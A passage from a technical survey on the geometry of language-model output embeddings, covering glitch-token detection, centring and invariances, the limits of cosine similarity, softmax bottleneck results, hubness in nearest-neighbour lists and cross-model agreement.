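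Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, studied how word frequency shapes embeddings during the training of two untied models, Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B. They compared words by the rank order of the entries in their vectors, which ignores vector length. The similarities between vectors matched human similarity ratings and grammatical classes best after about 15% of training, but words of similar frequency continued to move closer together after that. Rare words also kept traces of their random initialisation, which the most frequent words lost. The main frequency results are for Pythia's input embeddings. These traces may not last as long in the unembedding matrix, because output vectors receive a gradient at every position.

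### Finding under-trained tokens

Some tokens are so rare in training that their vectors contain almost no information about how the tokens are used. This happens because developers usually build the tokeniser separately from the model, often from different text. GPT-2's tokeniser, for example, has a token for the username " SolidGoldMagikarp". People call these glitch tokens because a model that receives one may be unable to repeat it and may produce garbled text.

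Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found a way to detect them from the unembedding matrix. Because tokens that never occur receive their pushes in the same contexts, their output vectors end up pointing in a similar direction. The method has three steps:

- Choose some tokens that training text cannot contain, such as reserved placeholders or bytes that valid text never uses, and average their output vectors.
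- Compute the cosine between this average and every row of the matrix. The closest rows are the suspects.
- Ask the model to repeat each suspect. A token counts as confirmed if the model gives it less than a 1% probability under every prompt.

For untied models, Land and Bartolo chose suspect tokens by the length of their input embeddings instead. Many training set-ups shrink all weights slightly at each step, and nothing counteracts this for a token that never appears in the training data, so its input embedding approaches zero. This method needs no reference tokens, but it fails if the developers did not shrink the input embeddings.

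They tested the 2% of tokens that looked most suspicious in each model. Among models with tied weights, where they used the output vectors to choose which tokens to test, they confirmed 3,161 of 5,117 in Gemma 2B, 67 of 999 in GPT-2 XL and 75 of 5,012 in Command R+. Across all models, confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary. Models that reused another developer's large tokeniser had some of the highest counts.

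OLMo v1.7 7B, an untied model, allowed a stronger check because its training data are public. The cosine similarity between a token's unembedding row and the average row of the unused tokens tracked how often the token occurred in training, from absent tokens to the most common ones. This is direct evidence that an untied unembedding matrix encodes frequency in the directions of its rows, and that under-trained tokens lie at one end of a continuous scale.

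Miyashita recounts that Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) had earlier found glitch tokens clustered near the mean of the embedding space in GPT-2 and GPT-3. That finding is compatible with the previous description when the offset is large. Most tokens in a vocabulary are rare and have drifted in much the same direction as the unused ones, so the mean lies in that direction too.

Later studies extend this method or propose alternatives. *MUTANT* (2025), a study of tokenisers for Indian languages, added dummy tokens to the vocabularies of tied Llama-3.2-1B models before training, which provided a reference direction certain to be untrained. Miyashita describes two other detectors. GlitchHunter looks for dense clusters in a graph of token embeddings, and GlitchMiner searches for tokens that make the model's next prediction as uncertain as possible, without assuming any pattern in the embeddings. *GlitchPatch*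 (2026) defines glitch tokens entirely by behaviour, as tokens that a model cannot repeat, spell or count the characters of. Behavioural and geometric tests can give different results. For instance, a start-of-text marker is common as an input but is never the correct prediction, so its output vector can look untrained although the model handles it normally.

### What centring repairs and what it leaves

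Centring subtracts the mean row of the unembedding matrix from every row. This removes the offset that all the output vectors share, which would otherwise inflate their cosines, but it leaves every difference between rows unchanged, including differences due to token frequency.

Suppose four vectors have a first coordinate that represents frequency and a second that represents meaning. Two frequent tokens have the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), and two rare tokens have (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The mean is already zero, so centring changes nothing. The two rare tokens have opposite meanings but a cosine of 0.8, while a frequent token and a rare token with the same meaning have a cosine of −0.8. Under-trained tokens also stay together after centring, because it does not change their distances from one another. They can remain each other's nearest neighbours even if all they have in common is their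 absence from the training text.

Centring also does not correct unequal spread, in which the vectors vary much more along some directions than along others. The Coupled Adam models illustrate this because their offsets were already close to zero. In the 760M model trained on 20 billion tokens, the offset was 1% of the average vector length, and the matrix scored 0.94 out of 1 on a common measure of isotropy, or evenness across directions. Yet the matrix's largest singular value was about 23 times its smallest. The isotropy measure responds mainly to the offset, as Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk point out, so a high score does not mean the spread is equal. A few directions can still dominate the cosines in a centred matrix, whether those directions represent meaning, frequency or something else.

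## What the model's probabilities say about cosine similarity

Centring changes cosines throughout the unembedding matrix but leaves the model's predictions unchanged. This is a problem for inferring the model's behaviour from those cosines, because when two matrices give the same probabilities in every context, the predictions give no reason to prefer one matrix's cosines over the other's.

### Two changes that leave every probability intact

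Start with a shift, which adds the same vector b to every output vector. The logit of token y becomes

h·(w_y + b) = h·w_y + h·b

The extra term h·b is the same for every token, so it cancels in softmax. Centring sets b to minus the mean.

The other change is an invertible linear map, which can stretch, shear or rotate the space. Multiply every output vector by an invertible matrix A, and every hidden state by the inverse transpose of A:

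w′_y = A w_y and h′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀ h

h′·w′_y = hᵀ A⁻¹ A w_y = h·w_y

Even the logits stay the same in this case. The toy vocabulary shows the effect on the cosines when A triples one axis and the hidden state shrinks along that axis to compensate.

| Version | cat | dog | the | Hidden state | Cosine of "cat" and "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (1, 0.8) | (2, −1) | (2, 1) | 0.32 |
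| First axis tripled | (3, 1) | (3, 0.8) | (6, −1) | (0.67, 1) | 0.88 |
| Second axis tripled | (1, 3) | (1, 2.4) | (2, −3) | (2, 0.33) | −0.61 |

All three versions give logits of 3, 2.8 and 3. Cain (2026) also points out that, in neural networks generally, the choice of coordinates affects cosine similarity even when it doesn't affect what the network computes.

### What a final normalisation layer permits

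The shift is easy to make in a real model because it changes only the unembedding matrix. A function in the *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module of TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, centres the matrix because softmax cancels a constant added to every logit. In a model with tied weights, however, the shift would also alter the input embeddings, so the rewritten model needs separate embedding and unembedding matrices. The shift also fails to preserve the probabilities in Gemma 2, which applies its tanh formula to the logits before softmax, so a constant added to all of them no longer cancels.

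The linear map also has to change the hidden states, which come out of the normalisation layer on an ellipsoid. RMSNorm's division places them on a sphere, and its learned weights, called gains, stretch the sphere into that shape. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) uses this fact to show that a model's logits always lie on a high-dimensional ellipse. Tripling one column of the unembedding matrix and dividing the matching gain by three leaves the model's output unchanged, so an untied model with RMSNorm permits the stretches in the table.

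Rotations require changes throughout the network. Each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, and *ARO* (2026) notes that RMSNorm without a gain commutes with any rotation of that stream. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes how to remove the gains by multiplying them into the next weight matrix, after which the whole stream can be rotated freely. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves that if the gains stay in place and distinguish the coordinates, the only rotations or reflections still possible are those that reorder coordinates and flip their signs.

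Rotations alone do not change cosines, but combined with a new final gain they can change them in any way that an invertible linear map can. This is because every such map is a rotation, followed by a stretch along the axes and another rotation, and the last rotation does not change angles.

An analyst can remove the ambiguity by multiplying the final gain into the unembedding matrix and then centring the matrix. The hidden states then lie on a sphere, and only rotations and reflections map a sphere onto itself. If the contexts are varied enough to determine the sphere, every equivalent model with this architecture will have the same cosines. Without this step, two models that behave identically can have different cosines because their gains differ.

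### Any pair can have a cosine of 1 or −1

*Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* (Nielsen, 2026) shows that, for any two distinct output vectors in a softmax classifier, shifting all the output vectors by the same vector can make the pair's cosine either 1 or −1 without changing the model's probabilities.

The proof is to move the origin onto the line through the tips of the two vectors. The vectors then point in opposite directions (a cosine of −1) if the origin is between the tips, and in the same direction (a cosine of 1) if it is beyond either one. For example, the vectors (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) have a cosine of 0.8 before the move.

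- Adding (−0.75, −0.75) gives (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), with a cosine of −1.
- Adding (−1.25, −0.25) gives (−0.25, 0.25) and (−0.75, 0.75), with a cosine of 1.

The difference between the two vectors stays (0.5, −0.5), so the gap between their logits doesn't change. A shift chosen for one pair also moves all the other vectors, so shifting can't set every cosine in the matrix to an arbitrary value.

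Centring settles which shift to use, and dividing each vector by its length removes another source of trouble. Nielsen shows that neither step makes cosine a reliable guide to probability. Four vectors that are already centred and of length 1 illustrate why:

- a = (0.96, 0.28)
- b = (−0.96, 0.28)
- c = (−0.96, −0.28)
- d = (0.96, −0.28)

The vectors of a and b are nearly opposite, with a cosine of −0.84, while d's vector is the closest to a's, with a cosine of 0.84. With the hidden state (0, 10), however, a and b each get a probability of 49.8%, and c and d each get 0.2%. With the hidden state (10, 0), a and d tie for the highest probability instead. Whether a ties more often with b or with d depends on the hidden states that the model produces, which are not in the matrix.

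A linear map can even swap the two cosines. If we multiply the first coordinate of every unembedding vector by 0.28/0.96 and the second by 0.96/0.28, and divide the coordinates of the hidden states by the same factors, every probability stays the same. The map takes a to (0.28, 0.96), b to (−0.28, 0.96) and d to (0.28, −0.96). The vectors are still centred and have length 1, but the cosine between a and b is now 0.84 and the cosine between a and d is −0.84.

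### Differences between output vectors and the order of tokens

Token a ranks above token b when its logit is higher, that is, when h·(w_a − w_b) is positive. Each pair of tokens therefore divides the space of hidden states in two, along a boundary perpendicular to the difference between their output vectors, w_a − w_b. A given ranking of the whole vocabulary is possible only if some hidden state lies on the required side of every boundary.

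Nielsen and Grivas (2026), in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, prove that the cosines between all these differences determine which rankings a softmax model can produce. The cosines between the output vectors themselves don't determine this, as an example with four tokens shows. Three of the tokens have output vectors (0, 2), (−2, −1) and (2, −1), and the fourth has either (0.5, 0.5) or (2, 2). Both choices point in the same direction, so the cosines between output vectors are the same either way. With (2, 2), the hidden state (1, 1) ranks the fourth token first, with a logit of 4 against 2, −3 and 1 for the others. With (0.5, 0.5), no hidden state can rank it first.

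Cosines between differences don't change under a shift, because the shift cancels in the subtraction. They do change under a linear map, even though the set of possible rankings stays the same. These cosines therefore contain enough information to work out the possible rankings, plus some information that depends on the coordinates.

The result is different for a sigmoid classifier, which makes a separate yes-or-no decision about each label. Each label's boundary is at right angles to its vector, and Nielsen and Grivas show that the cosines between vectors determine which combinations of labels can occur together. They list word2vec as an example. The habit of comparing word vectors by cosine may therefore come partly from models where it was better justified.

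### Tokens that can never come first

With the vector (0.5, 0.5), the fourth token can never have a higher logit than all three of the others, because that point lies inside the triangle their vectors form. It equals half of the first vector plus an eighth of the second and three eighths of the third. Its logit is therefore the same weighted average of their logits in every context, and an average can't exceed the largest of the numbers averaged.

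A token can never rank first if its output vector lies inside the convex hull of the others. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, credit this rule to Demeter and colleagues (2020), who had found such tokens in small language models. Having too few dimensions also makes many complete rankings impossible. Four tokens have 24 possible orders, but in two dimensions a model without bias terms can produce only 12 of them. Changing the output vectors changes which orders the model can produce, but the number stays at 12. All orders are possible only when the number of dimensions is at least the number of tokens minus one, which is far more than any large language model has.

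Grivas and colleagues then checked whether unreachable tokens exist in practice. For each token, they searched for a hidden state that would give it the highest probability, and where the search failed they used linear programming, an exact method. They found no unreachable tokens in seven language models, including GPT-2 and BERT. Thirteen of 143 translation models had some, mostly stray characters and other rare fragments. Points are less likely to fall inside the hull in high dimensions. With 10,000 random vectors, they expected no unreachable tokens beyond about 30 dimensions.

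The shortage of dimensions also limits which probabilities the model can produce. The logits form a table with one row per context and one column per token. This table is the product of the hidden states and the output vectors, so its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, cannot exceed the model's width. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proves that if the table of a language's true log-probabilities has a rank more than one above the width, the model must get the distribution wrong in some context. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck.

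This restriction is weaker than it sounds. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that two dimensions are enough for a model to identify the most likely token and approximate its probability as closely as desired, whatever the vocabulary size. The output vectors can be spaced around a circle, so that none lies inside the convex hull of the others and each token gets the highest score for some direction of the hidden state. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, extend the result to several tokens at once, showing that even a randomly initialised output matrix can produce accurate probabilities for the m most likely tokens, for fairly large values of m.

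In a random matrix, "cat" is no closer to "dog" than to "the". If such a matrix can still express good probabilities for the leading candidates, accurate prediction does not by itself require related words to have similar output vectors. However, the bounds show only that suitable hidden states exist, and a network might not be able to learn to produce them from text.

Godey and Artzi argue that the bottleneck harms models by interfering with learning. The error signal that reaches the lower layers is a sum of output vectors, each weighted by the error in its token's probability. Errors that cancel in this sum have no effect on those layers. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models, the signal lost 95 to 99% of its size at this step. They also trained eight models with the same network but a final bottleneck of 32 to 4,096 dimensions. The widest reached the narrowest one's final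 loss about 16 times sooner. The arrangement of output vectors therefore affects what a model learns easily, even where it hardly restricts what the model could express. If two tokens have nearly the same output vector, mistaking one for the other produces almost no correction in the lower layers.

### How training chooses one solution

Nielsen's theorem concerns what the probabilities guarantee. Training does not select randomly among the equivalent solutions, so a trained matrix's cosines may well match word meanings, but showing this requires measuring the matrix.

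In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) work out how training determines this choice in a simpler case, linear recommender systems. These systems give each user and each item a vector, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two vectors. Steck and colleagues compare two ways of discouraging large values during training.

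If the penalty applies to the product of the user-side and item-side matrices, stretching an axis on one side and shrinking it by the same factor on the other changes neither the predictions nor the penalty. The cosines between items are therefore arbitrary. When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one such rescaling makes the cosine between every two different items zero. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, even moderate rescalings produced very different patterns of similarity while leaving the predictions unchanged.

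If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't change the cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best ones for measuring similarity in meaning. They compare the separate penalties to weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each training step. Weight decay also favours the centred version of a matrix, because it has the smallest total squared length of all the shifted versions. Adam's unequal steps can push the mean away from zero, so the offset in a finished model depends on the balance between the two effects.

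The random initial weights also affect how many tokens require the exact method to show that they can rank first. Grivas and colleagues compared Chinese-to-English translation models that differed only in these weights, and found 3 such tokens in one model and 366 in another.

In *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) accepts the mathematics of Steck and colleagues but blames the training objective for the problem. Bouhsine argues that the vectors can no longer be rescaled arbitrarily if training keeps each one at length 1, as it does in some image and sentence models. Normalising the vectors after training does not help, because the arbitrary scaling has already affected their directions.

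That concession covers most language models, because their output vectors can take any length during training. The proof also wrongly assumes that no rescaling of the axes can keep all the vectors at length 1. Stretching one axis and shrinking the other kept the four vectors a, b, c and d at length 1 and reversed their cosines. Such coincidences are unlikely in a large vocabulary if the only maps allowed are rescalings of the axes, but general linear maps have many more free parameters. A linear map changes squared lengths through a symmetric matrix, which in 2,880 dimensions has about 4.1 million independent entries. Fixing the lengths of GPT-OSS's 201,088 output vectors would impose only 201,088 conditions on those entries. Requiring the output vectors to have length 1 would therefore not determine their cosines, unless the hidden states also had to lie on a sphere.

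### Models with equal or nearly equal predictions

The shift and the linear map are also the only changes that preserve every probability, provided that the hidden states span the whole space and the differences between output vectors do too, a condition called diversity. Earlier researchers proved this result, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, builds on it. If two models of the same width assign equal probabilities in every context and one meets the diversity condition, an invertible linear map connects their hidden states, and its inverse transpose connects the differences between their output vectors, even if the models' earlier layers are entirely different.

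The probabilities therefore determine whether two output vectors coincide, whether one lies inside the hull of the others, and whether two differences are parallel. If "king" minus "queen" exactly equals "man" minus "woman" in one model, it does so in every equivalent model. But the probabilities don't determine lengths or angles, and cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors. A similarity measure that isn't affected by either change has to use more than the two output vectors being compared.

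Two separately trained models never agree exactly, and near-agreement guarantees much less about their representations than exact agreement would. The difference between two sets of probabilities is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and minimising the standard training loss also minimises the model's KL divergence from the data. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to matching their representations. In their construction, the output vectors are long, so each context gives almost all the probability to one label. To get the second model, they swap the vectors among the labels and move the hidden states to match. The top label stays the same in every context, and only the order among labels with almost no probability changes. The KL divergence between the models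 is therefore small, although their vectors are arranged completely differently.

They saw a similar effect in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, some of which performed equally well with dissimilar representations. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations. Text usually allows several plausible next tokens, which should constrain the arrangement more than a single correct label does. But most of the vocabulary still has almost no probability in any context.

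A stricter measure does give a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the models' centred logits directly, so that an unlikely token counts as much as a likely one. If these logits are close on average, the representations must be close to a linear map of each other. A small KL divergence implies a small logit distance only through a very loose bound:

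(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

Here τ is a lower limit on every probability in both models. With 201,088 tokens, τ can be at most 1/201,088, which makes the multiplier at least 120 million. For a KL divergence of 0.001, the bound would then allow a squared logit distance of at least 120,000.

The researchers also saw the difference between the measures when they trained student models to imitate a teacher. Students trained to match the teacher's logits did better than students trained to minimise KL divergence at preserving the concepts that a linear classifier could read from the teacher's representations. Those experiments used images and synthetic data, so researchers still need to measure how closely the output vectors of separately trained language models agree.

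## Nearest neighbours in the matrix: related words and junk hubs

A trained unembedding matrix might place related words close together, although the model's probabilities do not guarantee that the cosines between its output vectors match word meanings. The simplest check is to list a token's nearest neighbours. These lists often contain related words, but many also contain unrelated word fragments and control characters, and the same few strings appear repeatedly across lists.

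### Why high-dimensional spaces have hubs

Distances between random points become more alike as the number of dimensions grows, an effect called concentration of distances. If each coordinate of each point is drawn from a standard normal distribution, two points in d dimensions are typically about √(2d) apart, and the spread around that value stays at about 1 whatever d is. In 3 dimensions the typical distance is about 2.4, so some pairs are close and others far apart. In 300 dimensions it is about 24.5, and nearly every pair lies within a few units of that. Nielsen and colleagues sampled 10,000 such distances in 300 dimensions and found none below 20.

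When all distances are nearly equal, a small difference decides which point is nearest. Random points in 300 dimensions lie about 17.3 from their mean. A point 10% closer to the mean is about 23.3 from a typical other point, instead of 24.5, which makes it nearer than roughly nine-tenths of the other points. A point at the mean would be only about 17.3 from every other point, so it would be the nearest neighbour of almost all of them.

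The k-occurrence of a point is the number of other points that have it among their k nearest neighbours. The average is always k, because every point's list has k places. A hub is a point with a k-occurrence far above k. Since the total number of places is fixed, hubs leave fewer for other points. Researchers measure this imbalance by the skewness of the k-occurrences, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution and grows when a few points have very high values. Nielsen and colleagues regard a skewness of 3 as already high. In *GICDM* (2026), a paper on evaluating generative models, a simulation with 20,000 random points shows that hubs become more pronounced as dimensions are added.

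### Useful hubs in predictions

Nielsen and colleagues looked for hubs in OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. Only OPT uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. They set k to 10 and counted a token as a hub if its k-occurrence was at least 100.

Nielsen and colleagues first compared contexts with tokens, as a model does when it predicts the next token. They gave each model 50,000 passages of 20 words from each of three text collections (Pile10k, WikiText-103 and Bookcorpus). A context's nearest neighbours were the ten tokens the model gave the highest probability. They proved that this measure avoids concentration of distances unless the probabilities become nearly uniform, which does not happen in practice.

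Hubs appeared anyway, with a skewness above 40 for every model and text collection. They were mostly common tokens, such as "the", "and", the comma and the line break. A hub's k-occurrence correlated with the token's frequency in the text collection at 0.63 to 0.79. The hubs also depended on the kind of text. For Pythia's predictions on Pile10k, the correlation was 0.71 with word frequencies from Pile10k but only 0.25 with frequencies from Bookcorpus, a collection of novels.

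These hubs are sensible guesses. When Pythia's top prediction on Pile10k was a hub, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 28% for other tokens. Hub predictions were more accurate in all fifteen combinations of model and text collection, so correcting the hubs would remove something that helps the model.

### Junk hubs between tokens

Comparing output vectors with each other produces different hubs. The table gives the skewness for predictions on Pile10k, then for comparisons between tokens. Nielsen and colleagues used normalised Euclidean distance, which ranks neighbours in the same order as cosine similarity.

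| Model | Skewness, predictions | Skewness between tokens, Euclidean | Skewness between tokens, cosine | Hubs, cosine | Largest k-occurrence, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 53.3 | 133.8 | 187.7 | 131 | 17,868 |
| Llama-3-8B | 86.9 | 120.0 | 51.8 | 157 | 9,633 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 53.0 | 28.1 | 15.6 | 213 | 480 |
| OLMo-7B | 50.2 | 48.5 | 2.9 | 2 | 153 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 55.7 | 48.5 | 42 | 5,908 |

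With plain Euclidean distance, one Llama token was among the ten nearest neighbours of 75,630 others, well over half the vocabulary. The leading hubs were mostly junk. Pythia's were line breaks followed by long runs of spaces. OPT's included its padding marker and the placeholder "madeupword0000", and Llama's included long rows of block characters. OLMo's were fragments of real words, such as "glimp" and "supernat". The hubs did not follow word frequency, with correlations between −0.45 and 0.05 for Euclidean distance and between −0.18 and 0.00 for cosine. For some models, Nielsen and colleagues could not compute a correlation because none of the hubs occurred in the text.

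Concentration of distances only partly explains the hubs. In Pythia and OPT, even the closest pairs of output vectors were some distance apart, as the theory predicts. In OLMo, Mistral and Llama, the distances ranged down to zero, yet these models also had hubs. Nielsen and colleagues leave the reason open.

Vector length is one likely cause of hubs. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) describes the effect in input embeddings. If most vectors have length ρ and point in unrelated directions, two of them are about 1.41ρ apart. A very short vector is only about ρ from each of them, so it becomes a near neighbour of them all. Cosine ignores length, which is consistent with hubs nearly disappearing in OLMo under cosine, but the other four models still had dozens or hundreds.

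A large shared offset could produce the junk hubs. Suppose each output vector is the offset m plus a part of its own, and these parts point in unrelated directions. The cosine between tokens a and b is then about |m|² / (|w_a||w_b|), which is largest for tokens whose own part is small. An under-trained token with little besides the offset would therefore be close in angle to the whole vocabulary. Centring removes this advantage, because each token's dot products with all the output vectors then sum to zero. Nielsen and colleagues report no hub counts for centred vectors, so it is unclear how many hubs would remain.

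Pythia's training checkpoints show that high dimension alone does not produce hubs. Under cosine similarity, the matrix had no hubs at steps 512, 4,000 and 16,000, then 8 at step 64,000 and 213 at step 143,000, the end of training. The number of dimensions stayed the same throughout, so the cosine hubs must come from how training arranged the vectors.

Nielsen and colleagues also compared tokens using the model's own formula, a dot product followed by softmax. The resulting probabilities were almost uniform, and the top hubs were again mostly junk.

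### Correcting the neighbour lists

Analysts can lower the scores of tokens that are close to everything. A common way to do this is cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), which researchers developed for matching words between languages. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) gives the formula, written here for tokens a and b from one vocabulary:

CSLS(a, b) = 2 cos(a, b) − r(a) − r(b)

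Here r(a) is the average cosine between a and its k nearest neighbours. Usually k = 10, but this example uses k = 3 and a vocabulary of five tokens. Suppose that "cat" and "dog" have a cosine of 0.50, as do "rose" and "tulip", and that each animal has a cosine of 0.15 with each plant. The fifth token, a junk string, has a cosine of 0.55 with all four words, so it is the nearest neighbour of each.

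1. Calculate r for each token. The three nearest neighbours of "cat" are the junk string, "dog" and one of the plants, so r = (0.55 + 0.50 + 0.15) / 3 = 0.40. The other words have the same value. For the junk string, r = 0.55.
2. Score each pair. "Cat" and "dog" get 1.00 − 0.40 − 0.40 = 0.20. "Cat" and the junk string get 1.10 − 0.40 − 0.55 = 0.15.
3. Rank the neighbours again. "Dog" now comes first for "cat", and "tulip" comes first for "rose".

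The correction works here because the junk string is close to everything, while "dog" is close only to "cat" and the junk string. The correction lowers the junk string's rank but still leaves it second on every word's list.

Corrections of this kind have helped elsewhere. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that CSLS picked the right translation as the nearest neighbour more often than raw cosine did. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (Nielsen and Hansen, 2023) tested hub reduction by classifying texts by their nearest neighbours. For one sentence-embedding model, hub reduction cut the average error rate by 7 to 13% on three datasets.

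Nobody appears to have tested hub correction on an unembedding matrix. Nielsen and colleagues recommend it for comparisons between tokens but did not try it. A useful test would need to show that the corrected lists contain more related words or agree better with human ratings. A fall in skewness would not be enough, because CSLS penalises hubs by design.

Nielsen later doubted that the correction would be enough, because cosine between output vectors carries no reliable information about probabilities in the first place. One of Nielsen's examples has five centred vectors:

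- a = (1.4, −1)
- b = (1.4, 1)
- c = (−0.9, 0.3)
- d = (−1, 0)
- e = (−0.9, −0.3)

The two nearest neighbours of c by cosine are d and e. But c and e can never tie for the highest probability, because wherever their logits are equal, another token's logit is higher. Tokens b and c can tie for the highest probability, although their cosine is −0.6. For example, the hidden state (−0.7, 2.3) gives b and c a logit of 1.32 each, and every other token a lower one.

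This objection concerns the use of neighbour lists to explain predictions. A corrected list could still be a better guide to word meaning.

### Neighbourhoods that make sense

Many neighbourhoods are coherent even without correction. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) looked for a property that distinguishes the coherent ones. They ran principal component analysis on a token's nearest neighbours (1,200 in an earlier version of the paper) to find the directions along which the neighbours vary most. They defined the token's intrinsic dimension as the number of these directions needed to account for 95% of the variance.

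These are some of their examples from GPT-2 Medium, which has tied weights and vectors of 1,024 dimensions.

| Token | Intrinsic dimension | Some of its nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 508 | 57, 58, 54, 55 |
| But | 569 | BUT, theless, Yet, However, challeng |
| police | 577 | Police, cops, Officers, RCMP |
| Nissan | 599 | Mazda, Hyundai, Toyota |
| conspiring | 619 | plotting, suspic, challeng, theless |
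| ussed | 633 | uss, USS, Magikarp, mathemat |
| oit | 635 | mathemat, yip, theless, FontSize |

The neighbours of "police" and "Nissan" are related in meaning, not just spelling variants, so this matrix passes the neighbour test for some words. Some tokens in the table also look like hubs. "Theless" is a neighbour of "But", "conspiring" and "oit", which have little in common, and "mathemat" and "challeng" also recur. Nielsen and colleagues found similar truncated words, such as "neighb" and "disappe", among Pythia's leading hubs under cosine similarity.

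To test the pattern on more tokens, Lee and colleagues used ConceptNet, a large network of concepts joined by relations. For each of 500 random tokens, they counted the steps through the network to each of its 50 nearest neighbours, capping the count at five. Tokens with fewer steps to their neighbours got a higher coherence score. The score's rank correlation with intrinsic dimension was −0.67 in GPT-2 Medium and −0.45 in Llama-3-3B, so tokens with a lower dimension tended to have more coherent neighbours in those models. The opposite was true in Gemma-2-2B, where the correlation was +0.22. All three models have tied weights.

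The negative correlations may partly reflect the difference between whole words and fragments. A fragment like "ussed" is unlikely to have links in ConceptNet, so it would get a low coherence score whatever its neighbours were. Lee and colleagues also infer that the tokens lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around them. Their GPT-2 figures only weakly support this, because random vectors placed among the tokens had an average intrinsic dimension of 605, in the middle of the range for real tokens. The researchers put more weight on the ranking of tokens than on the absolute values.

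### Agreement between models

Lee and colleagues tested whether different models arrange the output vectors of the same tokens similarly, which would suggest that the arrangement is not an accident of training. They did this in three model families, each with a shared tokeniser. They sampled 20,000 tokens, calculated the cosine between every pair in each model, and correlated these cosines across models.

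In the Llama 3 family, the arrangement of the unembedding matrix was reproduced closely across model sizes, while that of the input embeddings was reproduced much less closely. The correlation between unembedding matrices was 0.94 for the 1B and 3B models, 0.87 for 1B and 8B, and 0.86 for 8B and 70B. The correlation between input matrices was only 0.01 for the 1B model, which has tied weights, and the 8B model, which does not. It was 0.41 for the 8B and 70B models, which are both untied.

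The four GPT-2 models, all tied, agreed with one another at 0.69 to 0.89. Agreement varied more among the Gemma 2 models, which are also tied. It was 0.70 between the 2B and 9B models, but only 0.39 and 0.36 between those two and the 27B model. One possible reason is that Google DeepMind trained the 2B and 9B models to imitate a larger model's predictions, but trained the 27B model on text alone.

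Local structure was also similar across models in the Llama family. Lee and colleagues approximated each output vector as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours, with weights that add up to one. Shifting, rotating or uniformly rescaling the whole matrix leaves these weights unchanged, but stretching a single axis can change them. The weights were similar across models for most tokens, but some tokens showed no similarity at all, and they suspect that these are under-trained.

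Intrinsic dimensions agreed less consistently. For 500 tokens, the correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.97 between Llama 3's unembedding matrices and from 0.74 to 0.96 between GPT-2's. In Gemma 2, the correlation was 0.52 between the two smaller models and close to zero between either of them and the largest.

Lee and colleagues tested the shared arrangement with steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal states to make a behaviour more or less likely. They fitted a linear map between two models' output vectors, using 100,000 tokens, and applied it to a steering vector from one model. In most cases the transferred vector changed the other model's behaviour much as that model's own steering vector did. For example, vectors from Llama-3-1B and 3B could steer the 8B model. An arbitrary linear map between output vectors would not be expected to work on steering vectors, because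 hidden states and output vectors have to change in opposite ways to keep the logits the same. The successful transfer therefore suggests that the two models' spaces differ by something close to a rotation and a change of scale.

Models in the same family probably share much of their training data, so agreement between them does not show that all language models would converge on the same arrangement. For one pair with the same tokeniser but different training data, GPT-NeoX-20B and OLMo-7B, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32. Both models have separate input and output matrices (untied weights), and Lee and colleagues do not specify which they compared, so the figure could understate the agreement between output vectors.

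Agreement across model families is stronger when researchers compare the models' predictions. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) gave the same texts to ten models, some of them not transformers, with four different tokenisers among them. For each model, Picozzi measured how much the next-token probabilities differed between every pair of contexts. The models' rankings of these differences correlated at 0.88 on average, compared with 0.61 for distances between last-layer internal states. Some of the gap could arise because distances between internal states depend on the coordinates a model uses, while probabilities do not. The experiment compared contexts, so it does not show that the models' output vectors for words are arranged alike.

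### Do the tokens lie on a smooth surface?

Some methods for analysing embeddings assume that the vectors lie on or near a manifold, a space that looks flat up close, like the surface of a sphere. A smooth manifold has the same number of dimensions everywhere, and moving a short distance in any direction leads gradually to other tokens.

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this assumption on input embeddings in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*. They counted how many tokens lie within a given radius of one token. On a d-dimensional manifold, this count grows in proportion to the radius to the power d, so a plot of log count against log radius is a straight line with slope d. A significant change of slope is evidence against a manifold at that token. They also tested a looser structure, called a fibre bundle, in which the slope may fall as the radius grows but may not rise.

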